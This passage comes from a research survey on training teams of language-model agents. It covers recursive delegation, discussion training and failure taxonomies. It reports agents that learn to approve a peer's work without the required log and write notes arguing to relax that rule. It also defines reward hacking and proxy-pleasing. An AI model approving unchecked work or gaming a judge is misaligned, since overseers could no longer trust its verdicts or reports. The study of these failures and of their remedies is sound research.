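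Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus in only one of their three main experiments, to get delegation started. In the other two, the untrained model already delegated enough, so they set $\lambda$ to zero, which means that a root that fails gets no reward, however well its children do.

### A common baseline and equal weight for each level

All nodes in a tree share a baseline computed from the roots of the other trees, because sub-tasks differ from tree to tree and have no natural comparison group. Gandhi and colleagues prove that this doesn't bias the update. The baseline depends only on other trees, so it is independent of what the node wrote, and its effect averages to zero.

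In a single batch, though, the shared baseline can give odd results. If $\lambda$ is 0 and no other root succeeds, a successful sub-agent gets +1 and a failed one gets 0. If every other root succeeds, they get 0 and −1 instead. If $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the other roots all score 1.4, a sub-agent that solves its task without children gets −0.4. A failed one would get −1.4, so training still favours success over many runs, but the signal is noisier than it would be with a baseline matched to the sub-task.

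Deeper levels often contain more nodes than the root level and could dominate the update. Gandhi and colleagues therefore weight each node at depth $d$ by

$$w_d = \frac{N}{(D+1)\,N_d}$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes in the batch, $N_d$ the number at depth $d$, and $D$ the greatest depth. If every tree had the shape of the bus team's, with one, three and two nodes on its three levels, the weights would be 2, 0.67 and 1. Each level then has the same total weight. The same rule can give a rare node enormous influence. If only one node in a batch of 128 trees reached the deepest level, it would count as much as all 128 roots together.

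The researchers tested both ideas on medium-difficulty crafting tasks, training each version for 100 steps. They compared local rewards with giving every sub-agent the root's reward.

| Rewards | With weighting by depth | Without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict for each node | 89% | 75% |
| The root's reward for every node | 79% | 61% |

Local verdicts raised the success rate by 10 to 14 points, and weighting the levels raised it by 14 to 18. How strongly each level counted therefore mattered at least as much here as which agent deserved credit, the focus of most discussion of joint training. These figures come from one synthetic game with exact verdicts, and the gain from local rewards could be smaller where a judge model makes mistakes.

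### Tasks that the model sets for itself

RAO's objective averages the expected reward over all levels of the tree:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{J_0(\theta) + J_1(\theta) + \dots + J_D(\theta)}{D+1}$$

Here $J_d(\theta)$ is the expected reward of a node at depth $d$ when the model has weights $\theta$. The developers choose the root tasks, but the model generates the tasks at every lower level, so those tasks change as its weights change.

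Amplification needs training questions that cover the sub-questions, but RAO doesn't, because any sub-task that a parent writes becomes a training task for the child. Sub-tasks are usually easier than the tasks they came from, so the model gets a curriculum without anyone preparing one. A root task that the model can't yet solve can produce sub-tasks that it already solves some of the time, and the model can learn from those.

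But RAO also needs a program or a judge that can assess work on tasks nobody has seen before. Amplification can instead produce a training answer to any question by asking H and the copies of X, although nobody checks that answer.

The curriculum also includes only the questions the model currently asks. If the bus team's sub-agent always asks for the rated range, its child will practise finding rated ranges and receive full reward for them. Only failure at the levels above the child can push the model to ask a better question.

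The objective as written counts every level equally, so a model could also cheat by writing trivial sub-tasks and solving them all to raise $J$. When $\lambda$ is zero, the actual update doesn't encourage this, because it weights each node's tokens by that node's own advantage and gives a parent no credit for its children's scores. A positive $\lambda$ restores some of the incentive.

Gandhi and colleagues attribute the recursive team's faster learning to both the curriculum and the local verdicts. The comparison above shows that the verdicts help, but no experiment isolates the effect of the curriculum, for example by training a single agent on the same sub-tasks.

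### The three experiments

The main experiments compare a recursive team with a single agent, both trained with reinforcement learning, on three tasks. In TextCraft-Synth, the crafting game, an agent must make a target item from ingredients that it may first have to make from other ingredients. In Oolong-Real, it answers questions about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons sessions. In DeepDive, it answers questions that require a chain of web searches.

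| | TextCraft-Synth | Oolong-Real | DeepDive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
| Context window in training, tokens | 8,000 or 40,000 | 32,000 | 40,000 |
| Context window in testing, tokens | 8,000 or 256,000 | 256,000 | 256,000 |
| Deepest delegation allowed in training | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Source of verdicts on sub-tasks | A program | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini |

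The recursive team won in all three. The table gives success rates, or for Oolong-Real the average score out of 100.

| Test | Single agent | Recursive team |
|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, small window, all tasks | 24 | 95 |
| TextCraft-Synth, small window, hard tasks | 0 | 88 |
| TextCraft-Synth, large window, all tasks | 73 | 96 |
| TextCraft-Synth, large window, hard tasks | 20 | 88 |
| Oolong-Real, all lengths | 20.3 | 32.0 |
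| Oolong-Real, about 175,000 tokens | 12.9 | 24.9 |
| DeepDive | 24 | 40 |

In TextCraft-Synth, both systems trained only on medium tasks, whose recipes nest four to six levels deep. On hard tasks, which nest seven to nine levels deep, the recursive team solved 88% and the single agent solved 20%. The team delegated up to ten levels down, although training had capped delegation at six. The single agent's large context window could hold any of the tasks, so a short context doesn't explain its lower score. When Gandhi and colleagues gave it 25 tries at each hard task and counted the task as solved if any try succeeded, it reached 48%, using about twice as many steps as the team.

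This is the strongest result in the paper, but the game is unusually well suited to delegation. A recipe lists the parts of an item, so the model can look up how to split the task. Each sub-task is a smaller version of its parent, and the instruction is just an item and a number, so a mistake like the bus team's "rated" can't occur. The algorithmic problems of 2018 also split this cleanly, but Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks need sub-tasks of different kinds, such as finding, checking and combining information.

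The team was also faster on hard tasks that both systems solved, averaging 73 seconds compared with 180, even though it took nearly three times as many steps. It ran 84% of its sub-agents in parallel.

Oolong-Real is closer to ordinary work. Every transcript has at least 55,000 tokens, more than the model could read at once during training. The recursive team learned to split the text into chunks and give each to a sub-agent, almost always with a single level of delegation. From roughly step 40 to step 80 of training, it printed the whole transcript into the root agent's context window and ran out of space, before returning to chunking. The single agent learned to search for keywords, which was fourteen times faster but less accurate. Its window in testing was large enough to read most transcripts in full, but it had learned to search under the smaller training limit. The result therefore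 shows that delegation helps when the task doesn't fit into one window during training, but it is weaker evidence about a single agent trained with enough room.

The judge on Oolong-Real also influenced how sub-agents found their answers. It was told to fail any sub-agent that used keyword matching, even if the answer was correct, unless the sub-agent read the text itself or had its own sub-agents read it. The judge, GPT-5-mini, wasn't a much stronger reader than the trained team. It scores about 35 on the benchmark, only slightly above the team's 32, although judging an answer about one chunk is easier than answering a question about a whole transcript.

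The team's score of 32.0 also beat the best of 25 attempts by the single agent (29.1), and the team used less than a third of the steps. A fixed relay scored 20.3. In the relay, copies of the model trained as a single agent read the chunks in turn, each passing a summary to the next. In this test, the relay structure added little to a model that had not trained to use it.

The DeepDive result is the least certain. The test had only 50 questions, of which the team solved 20 and the single agent 12. If these are treated as independent samples, the gap is about 1.7 standard errors. On questions that both solved, the team used 28 times as many tokens and took 18 times as long, since almost none of its delegations ran in parallel. The single agent got no repeated attempts on this benchmark, so some of the team's gain may come from doing more work.

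For DeepDive, the judge's instructions also say that a sub-task should fail for bad delegation even if its answer is right. Examples include forwarding nearly the whole goal to a child or trying to delegate past the depth limit. This guards against needless delegation only if the judge notices it. On the questions that only the team solved, the average maximum depth was 4, the cap. Gandhi and colleagues interpret this as extra effort on harder questions, but a model that delegates until it reaches the limit would produce the same average.

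Recursion didn't help on every task. On questions that required finding one email in an inbox, the recursive team learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

The main experiments lack two useful comparisons: a recursive team that relies on prompting alone, and one that trains only the root. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* makes the first comparison by re-running RAO on a version of TextCraft-Synth with an extra level of difficulty and shallower trees. RAO solved 68.9% of tasks, compared with 26.4% for the prompted team and 33.1% for the best trained single agent. Work on Recursive Language Models, described below, is relevant to the second.

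### AsyncThink, a trained team with one level of delegation

*The Era of Agentic Organization* (Chi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also trained one model as both orchestrator and sub-agent. Its system, AsyncThink, has no tools and splits up only the reasoning. The orchestrator writes a "fork" tag to hand a question to a sub-agent, continues thinking, and writes a "join" tag when it needs the answer. Sub-agents can't delegate further.

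Training began with examples written by GPT-4o that taught the format. Reinforcement learning followed, with one advantage for every token that the orchestrator and its sub-agents wrote. Besides a reward for correct answers, a run earned a bonus for parallel work:

$$R_\eta = \frac{\min(\eta/c,\ \tau)}{\tau}$$

Here $\eta$ is the average number of sub-agents at work, $c$ is the maximum number of agents that can run at once, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Once $\eta/c$ reaches $\tau$, more parallel work does not increase the bonus. Chi and colleagues added this cap because parallel work is usually easier to produce than correct answers, so a model might learn to maximize the bonus instead of answering correctly. Moonshot addressed the same risk by lowering its bonus to zero during training.

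The main test was a number puzzle that requires four different ways to reach a target. AsyncThink found all four in 89.0% of cases, compared with 68.6% for a single line of reasoning and 70.5% for two independent attempts with a vote. On competition mathematics it scored about the same as voting (38.7% for both on AIME-24, and 73.3% against 72.8% on AMC-23) but needed about 28% fewer sequential steps. The model could also split work on a kind of problem it hadn't been trained on. After training on number puzzles alone, it solved 89.4% of small Sudoku puzzles, compared with 84.2% for voting.

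Removing the capped bonus for parallel work lowered accuracy on the number puzzle to 85.3% and made runs longer. A different bonus, for delegating again after reading a sub-agent's answer, made training unstable and sometimes led the team to work nearly sequentially. When training skipped the format examples, the model learned to fork, but only one agent ever worked at a time, and accuracy fell to 64.8%.

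AsyncThink shows that one shared reward can train both roles of a single model when runs are short and at most four agents take part. It doesn't show that this would work in a deep tree. In RAO's comparison on the crafting game, sharing the root's reward lowered the team's score by 10 to 14 points.

### Training Recursive Language Models at the root

A Recursive Language Model keeps its input in a Python variable and writes code to inspect it, cut it up and call a language model on the pieces. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduced the design, and RAO's notebook closely resembles a variation on it. In the paper's experiments without training, deeper delegation helped some models and harmed others. On a task that requires comparing pairs of entries, GPT-5 improved from 58.0 to 76.0 as the permitted depth rose from one to three. On another aggregation task,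 Qwen3-Coder fell from 48.0 to 32.0 because it made many syntax errors, and calling further copies spread them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also reports redundant calls, broken formats and runaway token use.

So strong models can gain from deep trees without special training. RAO's results come from small models, which had more to learn.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 successful transcripts of a larger model working as the root. They left out the sub-agents' transcripts, reasoning that answering a sub-question takes much the same skill as answering any question. The model's scores on four tasks rose by a median of 28.3%.

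Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, extended this to reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 30 billion weights on short tasks, updating only on the tokens that the root wrote. On versions of the same six tasks that were 2 to 64 times longer, the trained system scored nearly as well as on the short ones. A model trained on the same tasks with the whole text in its context window improved much less on the long versions. They argue that this is because a longer task has more pieces, but each call still receives about the same input. For example, a root that has learned to label a list in batches can use the same program on a list eight times as long.

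This qualifies what RAO's results show about joint training. A team can generalize to longer tasks when the model is trained only on the root's outputs, provided it can already do the parts. The sub-agents run on the updated weights, unlike Moonshot's frozen ones, but they receive no reward for their own work.

The gains shrank when the new tasks didn't share the structure of the training tasks. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks raised the 30-billion-weight model's average score from 15.3 to 22.3. That was no better than the 22.6 the untrained model scored when it received the text directly. The model also learned to delegate less, and the share of its runs that used any sub-agent fell from 49.5% to 35.8%. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, gained only 2.4 points, though it made more than twice as many calls to sub-agents per run. Reinforcement learning on the outcome can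 therefore raise a weak model's score while teaching it to avoid delegation, as Moonshot feared.

Training on demonstrations worked better than reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 5.5 studied each benchmark's task family, proposed a way to split the tasks, and built artificial tasks that called for the same split. In some of these, prepared answers replaced the sub-agents. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 46.1 before training, 52.9 after reinforcement learning on the artificial tasks, and 58.5 after imitating about 9,500 successful transcripts, most of them from the root agent. The model trained by imitation, RLM-27B, delegated in 97% of runs. But it didn't have to discover how to split the tasks, because a stronger model that knew the task families had supplied the splits.

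A final test compared telling a model to delegate with training it to do so. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab chained four tasks so that solving one revealed the next. RLM-27B solved 97.5% of these tasks when given them one at a time. Without a suggestion to delegate, it worked through each chain in one long transcript and completed 55.2% of chains. When its instructions suggested solving one task and passing the rest to a new copy, it completed only 47.2%. After fine-tuning on examples of that handover, it completed 77.5%.

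Four independent tasks, each solved 97.5% of the time, would all be solved about 90% of the time, so working through the chain still lowered the success rate. The same fine-tuning cut the original Qwen3.8-27B's completed chains from 19.3% to 9.9%. That model solved only 57.7% of the individual tasks, and learning to hand over the rest of a chain didn't help it solve them.

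## Whether training removes coordination failures that prompting leaves

Suggesting a handover made RLM-27B complete fewer chains of tasks, while training it on handovers made it complete more. Few studies compare telling agents to cooperate with training them to do so, and this one counted only completed chains. A team may complete more chains because its handovers improved or because each member got better at working alone. To tell which, researchers need more comparisons that count coordination failures as well as correct answers.

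### Four systems to compare

A fair test measures a single agent and a team, each before and after training. Let $S_0$ and $T_0$ be the accuracy of the prompted single agent and the prompted team, and $S_1$ and $T_1$ the accuracy of the trained ones. The effect of training on teamwork is then

$$(T_1 - S_1) - (T_0 - S_0)$$

which is how much training adds to the team's lead over a single agent.

Wu and colleagues come close to running this test. Training took their team from one point behind a single agent to seven points ahead, a relative gain of 8 points. But the single agent's final score of 66.5% comes from a model that trained in a team and then worked alone. If a model trained to work alone had scored 70%, the relative gain would have been 4.5 points.

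If a study omits the prompted team, as the main experiments on recursive teams by Gandhi and colleagues do, the trained team's lead might have existed before training. If it omits the trained single agent, training may have taught the model the task rather than teamwork. If it omits the prompted single agent, it is unclear whether the prompted team coordinated poorly or the model was too weak for the task.

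The systems also need equal computation, in training and in use. A team of four produces four transcripts per attempt, so it trains on more material than a single agent making the same number of attempts. *s³* (2026) corrects for this by giving the solo learner 32 attempts at each problem, so both learners train on 512 agent transcripts per update. The demonstrations used before reinforcement learning also match, except that the solo learner's come from explorers that do not communicate.

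At inference time, a single agent can use the team's budget for repeated attempts. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) includes one control that takes the most common of three answers from a solo-trained agent, and another that lets the agent write a longer response. A third control uses the solo-trained weights in every role of the team. If that team does as well as one trained together, joint training has taught the members the task but nothing extra about cooperation.

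Studies of untrained teams show how much the budget matters. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) gave a single agent and a three-role team the same number of model calls. The team led by 1.5 percentage points, well within the noise. Even with two to three times as many calls, the team only matched the single agent. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports the opposite for larger budgets. The best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and the teams scored 27% higher on average. This comparison matched the number of agents, not calls, so the teams may have used more computation. The tasks also differ, so researchers can't apply $T_0 - S_0$ from one study to another.

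Accuracy can also stay high while coordination breaks down. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) studied teams whose roles and connections an algorithm had optimised for one kind of question, without changing any weights. A team optimised for legal questions scored 41.8% on university science problems, while the team optimised for science scored 38.9%. Yet the legal team's score for keeping to assigned roles fell to 22% of what it had been on legal questions. That score compares the wording of an agent's role with the wording of its output, so a legal role will get a low score on physics almost automatically. Still, the example shows why a right answer is poor evidence of teamwork, because the agents had largely dropped their roles and the model was strong enough to solve the problems anyway.

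### A taxonomy of failures in prompted teams

Mert Cemri and colleagues, mostly at Berkeley, published the most widely used list of such failures in 2025. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, sorts fourteen types of failure, drawn from hundreds of annotated runs, into three groups. The first comes from the system's design, such as agents that disregard their role or repeat steps. The second arises between agents, such as when one ignores another's input or goes ahead without asking for a missing detail. The third is missing or incorrect verification. The sub-agent in the bus team that never asked about the climate belongs to the second group, and the orchestrator that accepted the brochure's figure belongs to the third.

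A language model can apply the MAST list of failures to new runs, which makes it practical to count failures before and after training. In December 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with IBM Research to apply MAST to agents that handle IT incidents. Benchmarks for these agents usually give only a success rate.

A fixed list of failure types, such as MAST, misses some failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures reported on GitHub and found that 63% belonged to types without a counterpart in MAST, though MAST distinguished more finely between coordination failures. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives a separate list from each system's runs. Lists for six subject areas overlapped little, averaging 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

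These lists can also improve a system without training. On a set of programming tasks, an agent that reviewed its own work solved 60% with free-form criticism, 68% with MAST as a checklist and 70% with a list made for it. This test used a single agent, but it suggests that a prompted team should check its work against its known failures before anyone concludes that only training can help.

Failures also need counting in successful runs. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 debates between prompted agents that ended in a wrong answer, and 500 that ended in a right one. At least one error occurred in 91.2% of the successful debates. Mistakes in reasoning were equally common in both groups, at 35%. The differences lay in what the agents did next:

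| Failure | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Failing to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |

The result in the last row is partly true by definition, since a debate that ends in a wrong answer has failed to recover from something. The other two rows are more informative. Enlarging the team from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, but letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. If a study trains a team and also gives it a search tool, researchers could easily attribute the tool's effect to training.

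### Failures counted before and after training

The evidence on trained teams is uneven. The table lists five common failures and, for each, the closest available measure of how often it occurred before and after training.

| Failure | Closest available measure |
|---|---|
| Poor delegation | How often agents delegate, and how often the task succeeds |
| Information lost in hand-offs | Share of helpful and harmful reports |
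| Missing verification | Approvals given without the required evidence |
| Repeated work | Number of steps |
| Stopping too early or too late | None |

Training helps some teams that delegate badly. In the re-run of the crafting game in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, the trained team solved more than twice as many tasks as either the prompted team or the best trained single agent. However, this result measures successes, not delegation errors, and the game's recipes supply the right way to split a task. On harder benchmarks, reinforcement learning made one recursive model delegate less often, a mild form of serial collapse. Zhang notes that training with a shared reward can also lead the orchestrator to send nearly all the work to one sub-agent that is only slightly better than the rest. The survey found no general remedy.

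In Wu and colleagues' direct count of hand-offs, the share of helpful reports rose under filtered credit and fell under shared credit. The labels cover only reports sent up to the orchestrator. In the bus example, the failure was in the instruction sent down, which left out the winter, and a judge that compares a report with its instruction may find nothing wrong.

Training can also make communication worse by rewarding habits that prompting does not reward. According to Zhang, orchestrators send more messages when a judge scores each one, and some copy a sub-agent's summary into the main record, which looks like progress but adds no information.

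Repeated work is harder to interpret, because successful teams repeat themselves too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that investigate faults. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. Incorrect verification distinguished the two much better, occurring in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Wu's trained team needed fewer critical steps, which may mean less repetition, but that measure doesn't detect when two sub-agents run the same search in parallel.

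There is no direct evidence on whether training helps an orchestrator decide when to stop. Zhang divides an orchestrator's work into deciding when to start a sub-agent, whom to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. As of May 2026, none of the 84 entries in the survey's pool explicitly trained the decision to stop. Teams stopped when an outside check confirmed the answer or when they reached a fixed number of steps. Zhang suggests giving the orchestrator a separate action for stopping and rewarding it for accuracy minus a penalty for further work.

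An outcome reward can still affect stopping indirectly. During training, Feng and colleagues' search team learned to stop calling its search agent and so began stopping too early, even though no reward directly addressed that decision.

### MAPoRL and the training of discussions

Agents can verify answers during a discussion by reading one another's answers and revising their own. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to do this well. Each agent answers a question alone, then sees all the answers and writes a new one, for a fixed number of turns. A majority vote decides the final answer.

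The reward comes from a verifier, a separate model trained to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. An agent's answer earns its own verifier score and also a share of the scores that follow it. For agent $a$ at turn $t$, with $A$ agents and $T$ turns, the reward is the expected value of

$$\frac{V(s_{t,a}) + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, \frac{1}{A}\sum_{j=1}^{A} V(s_{t',j})}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}}$$

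where $V(s_{t,a})$ is the verifier's score for that agent's answer, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later turns count. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and one turn remains. An answer that scores 0.4, after which the agents' answers average 0.8, earns 0.6. An answer that scores 0.6, after which the average drops to 0.4, earns only 0.5. An agent can therefore gain from a weak answer that helps the others.

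Park and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, in pairs over three turns and tested it in groups of three. They also trained it on one kind of question and tested it on another, using GSM8K's word problems and ANLI, in which a model judges whether one statement follows from another. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Trained on, tested on | Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
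|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| ANLI, GSM8K | Trained | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| GSM8K, ANLI | Untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| GSM8K, ANLI | Trained | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

The untrained agents became less accurate after discussion, while the trained ones improved with each turn. On GSM8K, the trained group finished 8.0 points ahead, with the untrained group 3.7 points below the accuracy without discussion and the trained group 4.3 points above it. The model had not trained on the kind of question in the test, so it must have learned something about discussion that carries over to other kinds of questions. Accuracy was measured against the true answers, so these results don't just reflect a higher score from the verifier.

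Training on the same subject did not make the model noticeably better at answering alone, which also supports this reading. On GSM8K questions without discussion, the untrained model scored 60.9% and the trained ones 60.4% and 61.1%. On both kinds of question, agents also changed right answers to wrong ones less often as training went on.

Park and colleagues added bonuses for particular behaviours. A bonus for adopting a correct majority view widened the margin between good and bad changes of mind from 0.176 to 0.192. They report a 2.57% improvement from a bonus for abandoning an incorrect majority view, but the proportions they list give a margin of 0.068 both with and without it. They describe the gain from combining all the bonuses as relatively modest.

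When Park and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate the best tenth of 12,800 discussions among untrained models, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 11 points at both the second and the third turn. Imitation had worked better than reinforcement learning for RLM-27B, but the transcripts for RLM-27B used splits that a much stronger model had designed. Park and colleagues' transcripts came from the same weak discussions that needed fixing.

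The abstract of *MAPoRL* claims that training agents individually is not enough to produce effective collaboration. The evidence in the main text is a simplified game without language models. In each turn, a player either contributes to a joint solution, for a small immediate reward $R_{\text{col}}$, or works independently, for a larger one, $R_{\text{ind}}$. If the players contribute often enough, both receive a still larger reward, $R_{\text{syn}}$. In the shortest version, with two turns and one contribution needed, a player facing a partner who contributes with probability $\pi$ should contribute when

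$$(R_{\text{syn}} - R_{\text{ind}})\,\pi \geq R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}}$$

With rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 1, that means a partner who contributes at least 40% of the time. In games of 10 and 20 turns, a player optimised against a fixed partner tended not to contribute, even when the partner contributed 70% of the time. Two players who adapted to each other contributed far more.

The game shows that an agent can learn to be uncooperative if its partner never changes. It does not show that language models do, because the payoffs are assumed and the cooperative result is a computed equilibrium, not learned through training. The experiments with language models do not include an agent trained alone. That comparison could matter a great deal on GSM8K, where ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's single model by more than five points. *MAPoRL* therefore supports the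 claim that, at least in small models, training fixes discussions that are still harmful after prompting, but it does not show whether training a team is the best use of that training.

### The peer-verification game

The clearest count of a failure before and after training concerns agents that check each other's work. Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang (2026) designed a game in which two agents, neither of which manages the other, come to approve work they have not checked. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model not to do this.

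A game has ten episodes. In each, the two agents use tools to solve separate tasks, such as analysing code or extracting records, and everything they do is logged. They then exchange messages for five rounds, after which each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule is that an agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete log. A log typically has between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, but a message can hold only 200, so each agent can send about 1,000 in total and both must reject to follow the rule.

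After the verdicts, each agent learns whether its own was correct, and both agents earn 10 points for each correct verdict. Each agent then writes a private note, which it keeps in memory for later episodes.

An agent that obeys the rule will usually be told it was wrong, because the other agent's work is correct about 87% of the time. In one run, an agent that had rejected twice wrote that it should accept if the answer "matches what I find". In the next episode it accepted and was told it was right. Once both agents have made this change, they approve each other's work in almost every episode. Shi and colleagues call this collusion, though it requires no secret agreement or intention to deceive.

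Across ten models, such mutual approval appeared in 93.6% of games, and stronger models were not safer. On ten test games, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks (91.5%), but both agents accepted without the log in 82% of episodes. With Gemma 4 31B, both did so in only 14% of episodes while solving 86% of tasks, so this behavior also depends on something other than skill.

### Why ordinary feedback rewards unchecked approval

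Let $p$ be the probability that the other agent's work is correct. Without the log, the verdict earns an expected $10p$ points if the agent accepts and $10(1-p)$ if it rejects. At $p = 0.87$, those are 8.7 and 1.3 points. An agent that tries to maximise its points will therefore accept, which breaks the rule, and training it on those points would strengthen this behaviour.

An obvious remedy is an extra penalty for accepting bad work. Luo, Fu and colleagues consider a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, with a further penalty $\lambda$ when the agent accepts work that is incorrect. Rejecting without the log then has the higher expected reward only if

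$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

The penalty must exceed about 11 at $p = 0.87$ and 36 at $p = 0.95$, so it has to grow as the agents get better at their tasks. A penalty that works at the start of training may be too small by the end, but a very large one lets a few rare mistakes dominate the updates.

Giving one score to a whole game can also reinforce the behavior that the score penalizes. Suppose an agent loses a point each time it accepts without the log, and it does this once in each of three games and twice in a fourth. The scores are −1, −1, −1 and −2. The first three are above the average of −1.25, so group-relative training reinforces everything the agent did in those games, including accepting without the log.

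### The PROVE training method

PROVE stands for "Protocol Reinforcement from Verified Evidence". During training, the agents see the same misleading feedback as before, but the updates use a different reward:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, verdict correct | +1 | +1 |
| Complete log received, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No complete log received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better for every value of $p$. A correct verdict with the log earns more than a rejection without it, so the agent has no reason to reject everything. A program searches the messages for the log's text to check whether it arrived, so neither agent's claims can affect the result.

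Each output gets credit for what it influenced. For example, a private note gets the reward of the agent's next verdict, and a message gets the average of both agents' verdict rewards. Training compares each output with the corresponding output in other runs of the same game. An acceptance without the log therefore gets a negative advantage if the agent rejected at that point in another run, even when the rest of the game went well.

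PROVE uses the same weights to solve tasks and review the results, so training the model to review can make it worse at solving tasks. PROVE therefore also trains the task-solving outputs, with a reward of +1 if the agent's own answer is correct and −1 if not.

Luo, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each, which was long enough for the habit to form. They then tested it on ten-episode games built from ten task sequences held out of training.

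| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Single verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Games with at least one such joint acceptance | 100% | 10% |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

Joint acceptance fell by 64 points (95% interval 58 to 69), so chance does not explain the fall. The difference in task success has an interval from −5.2 to +4.0 points. Training may not have reduced task success, but a loss of a few points would be hard to detect in a test of this size.

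The ablation removed only the reward for the agents' own tasks. After four updates, on games of six episodes, the results were:

| Version | Episodes with joint acceptance | Own tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3% | 85.8% |
| Trained without the task reward | 25.0% | 80.8% |
| Full method | 8.3% | 86.7% |

Training on verdicts alone made the agents worse at their own work, as feared, and also left more unchecked approvals. The ablation does not include a version trained on the game's own points, so the claim that such training would entrench the habit rests only on the calculation above.

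Rewording the rule did not help the untrained model. Even when told that an excerpt or a description of the log is not enough, both agents accepted without the log itself in 51.7% of episodes. The trained model did so in none. It also mostly followed the rule when paired with an untrained partner, accepting without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 69% for the partner. So the improvement does not depend on having a trained partner.

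Trained agents still write notes that argue for relaxing the rule, but less often. After being told that a rejection was wrong, the untrained model wrote such a note in 78% of cases and the trained model in 32%. The next verdict followed the note 72% of the time before training and 9% afterwards. These percentages are approximate because a keyword search identified the notes, but the drop in acceptances does not depend on that search.

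The gain is smaller when messages are long enough to carry the log. Acceptances of correct work backed by the complete log rose from 40.5% to 50.5% of verdicts, and the interval for this increase reaches down to zero. Approvals of incorrect work fell from 9.8% to 4.0% of verdicts across both versions of the game. They fell from 10.5% to 0.5% in the version with short messages, which implies a fall from only about 9% to 7.5% in the version with long messages. Most of the incorrect work that the trained agents stopped approving was therefore work they could not check, and they also rejected correct work they could not check.

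PROVE needs a rule that states what evidence a decision requires, and a check that the agents can't influence. Many rules have this form, such as "approve code only after its tests pass." In the bus team, the orchestrator could accept a range figure only with the page it came from, and a program could confirm that the page had arrived. But the program could not check whether a figure for flat roads and mild weather applies to hills in January.

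## When one level of the team is trained to satisfy another

PROVE takes its reward from a program that searches for a log, so no agent can raise the reward by arguing well. Few tasks can be checked this way. In many trained teams, a model judges the work of one level on behalf of another, and its judgment determines which behaviour training reinforces. An agent can then increase its reward by satisfying the judge in ways that don't help with the task.

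### What counts as proxy-pleasing

Proxy-pleasing is behaviour that raises the score one level of a team gives another without improving the team's real result. Let $s$ be that score and $u$ the true value of the team's result. A behaviour $b$ is proxy-pleasing, compared with an alternative $b'$ open to the same agent, if

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid b] > \mathbb{E}[s \mid b'] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[u \mid b] \leq \mathbb{E}[u \mid b']$$

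Either level's reward can depend on the other. An orchestrator, or a judge model standing in for it, can score a sub-agent's report, and the orchestrator's own reward can include its sub-agents' scores. No agent has to intend to deceive in either case, because training reinforces whatever scored higher.

Ordinary reward hacking is a wider category than proxy-pleasing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the true objective and the reward the proxy gap. Under its definition, a model hacks its reward when training shifts it towards outputs that raise the reward but lower the true value. The reward usually comes from outside the team, for example from a test program or a fixed judge. In proxy-pleasing it comes from another part of the team, whose weights may also be changing. The definition of proxy-pleasing above also covers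 waste that leaves the result no worse.

Free-riding is different because the idle agent raises nobody's score and only shares in a reward that others earned. Peer collusion, like the unchecked approvals in the verification game, happens between agents at the same level and can arise without training.

Zhang lists five forms of reward hacking that recur in agent teams. Only some of them fit the definition.

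| Form | What happens | Proxy-pleasing? |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-parallelism | The orchestrator launches sub-agents that do no useful work | Only if the reward includes the sub-agents' scores, not just their number |
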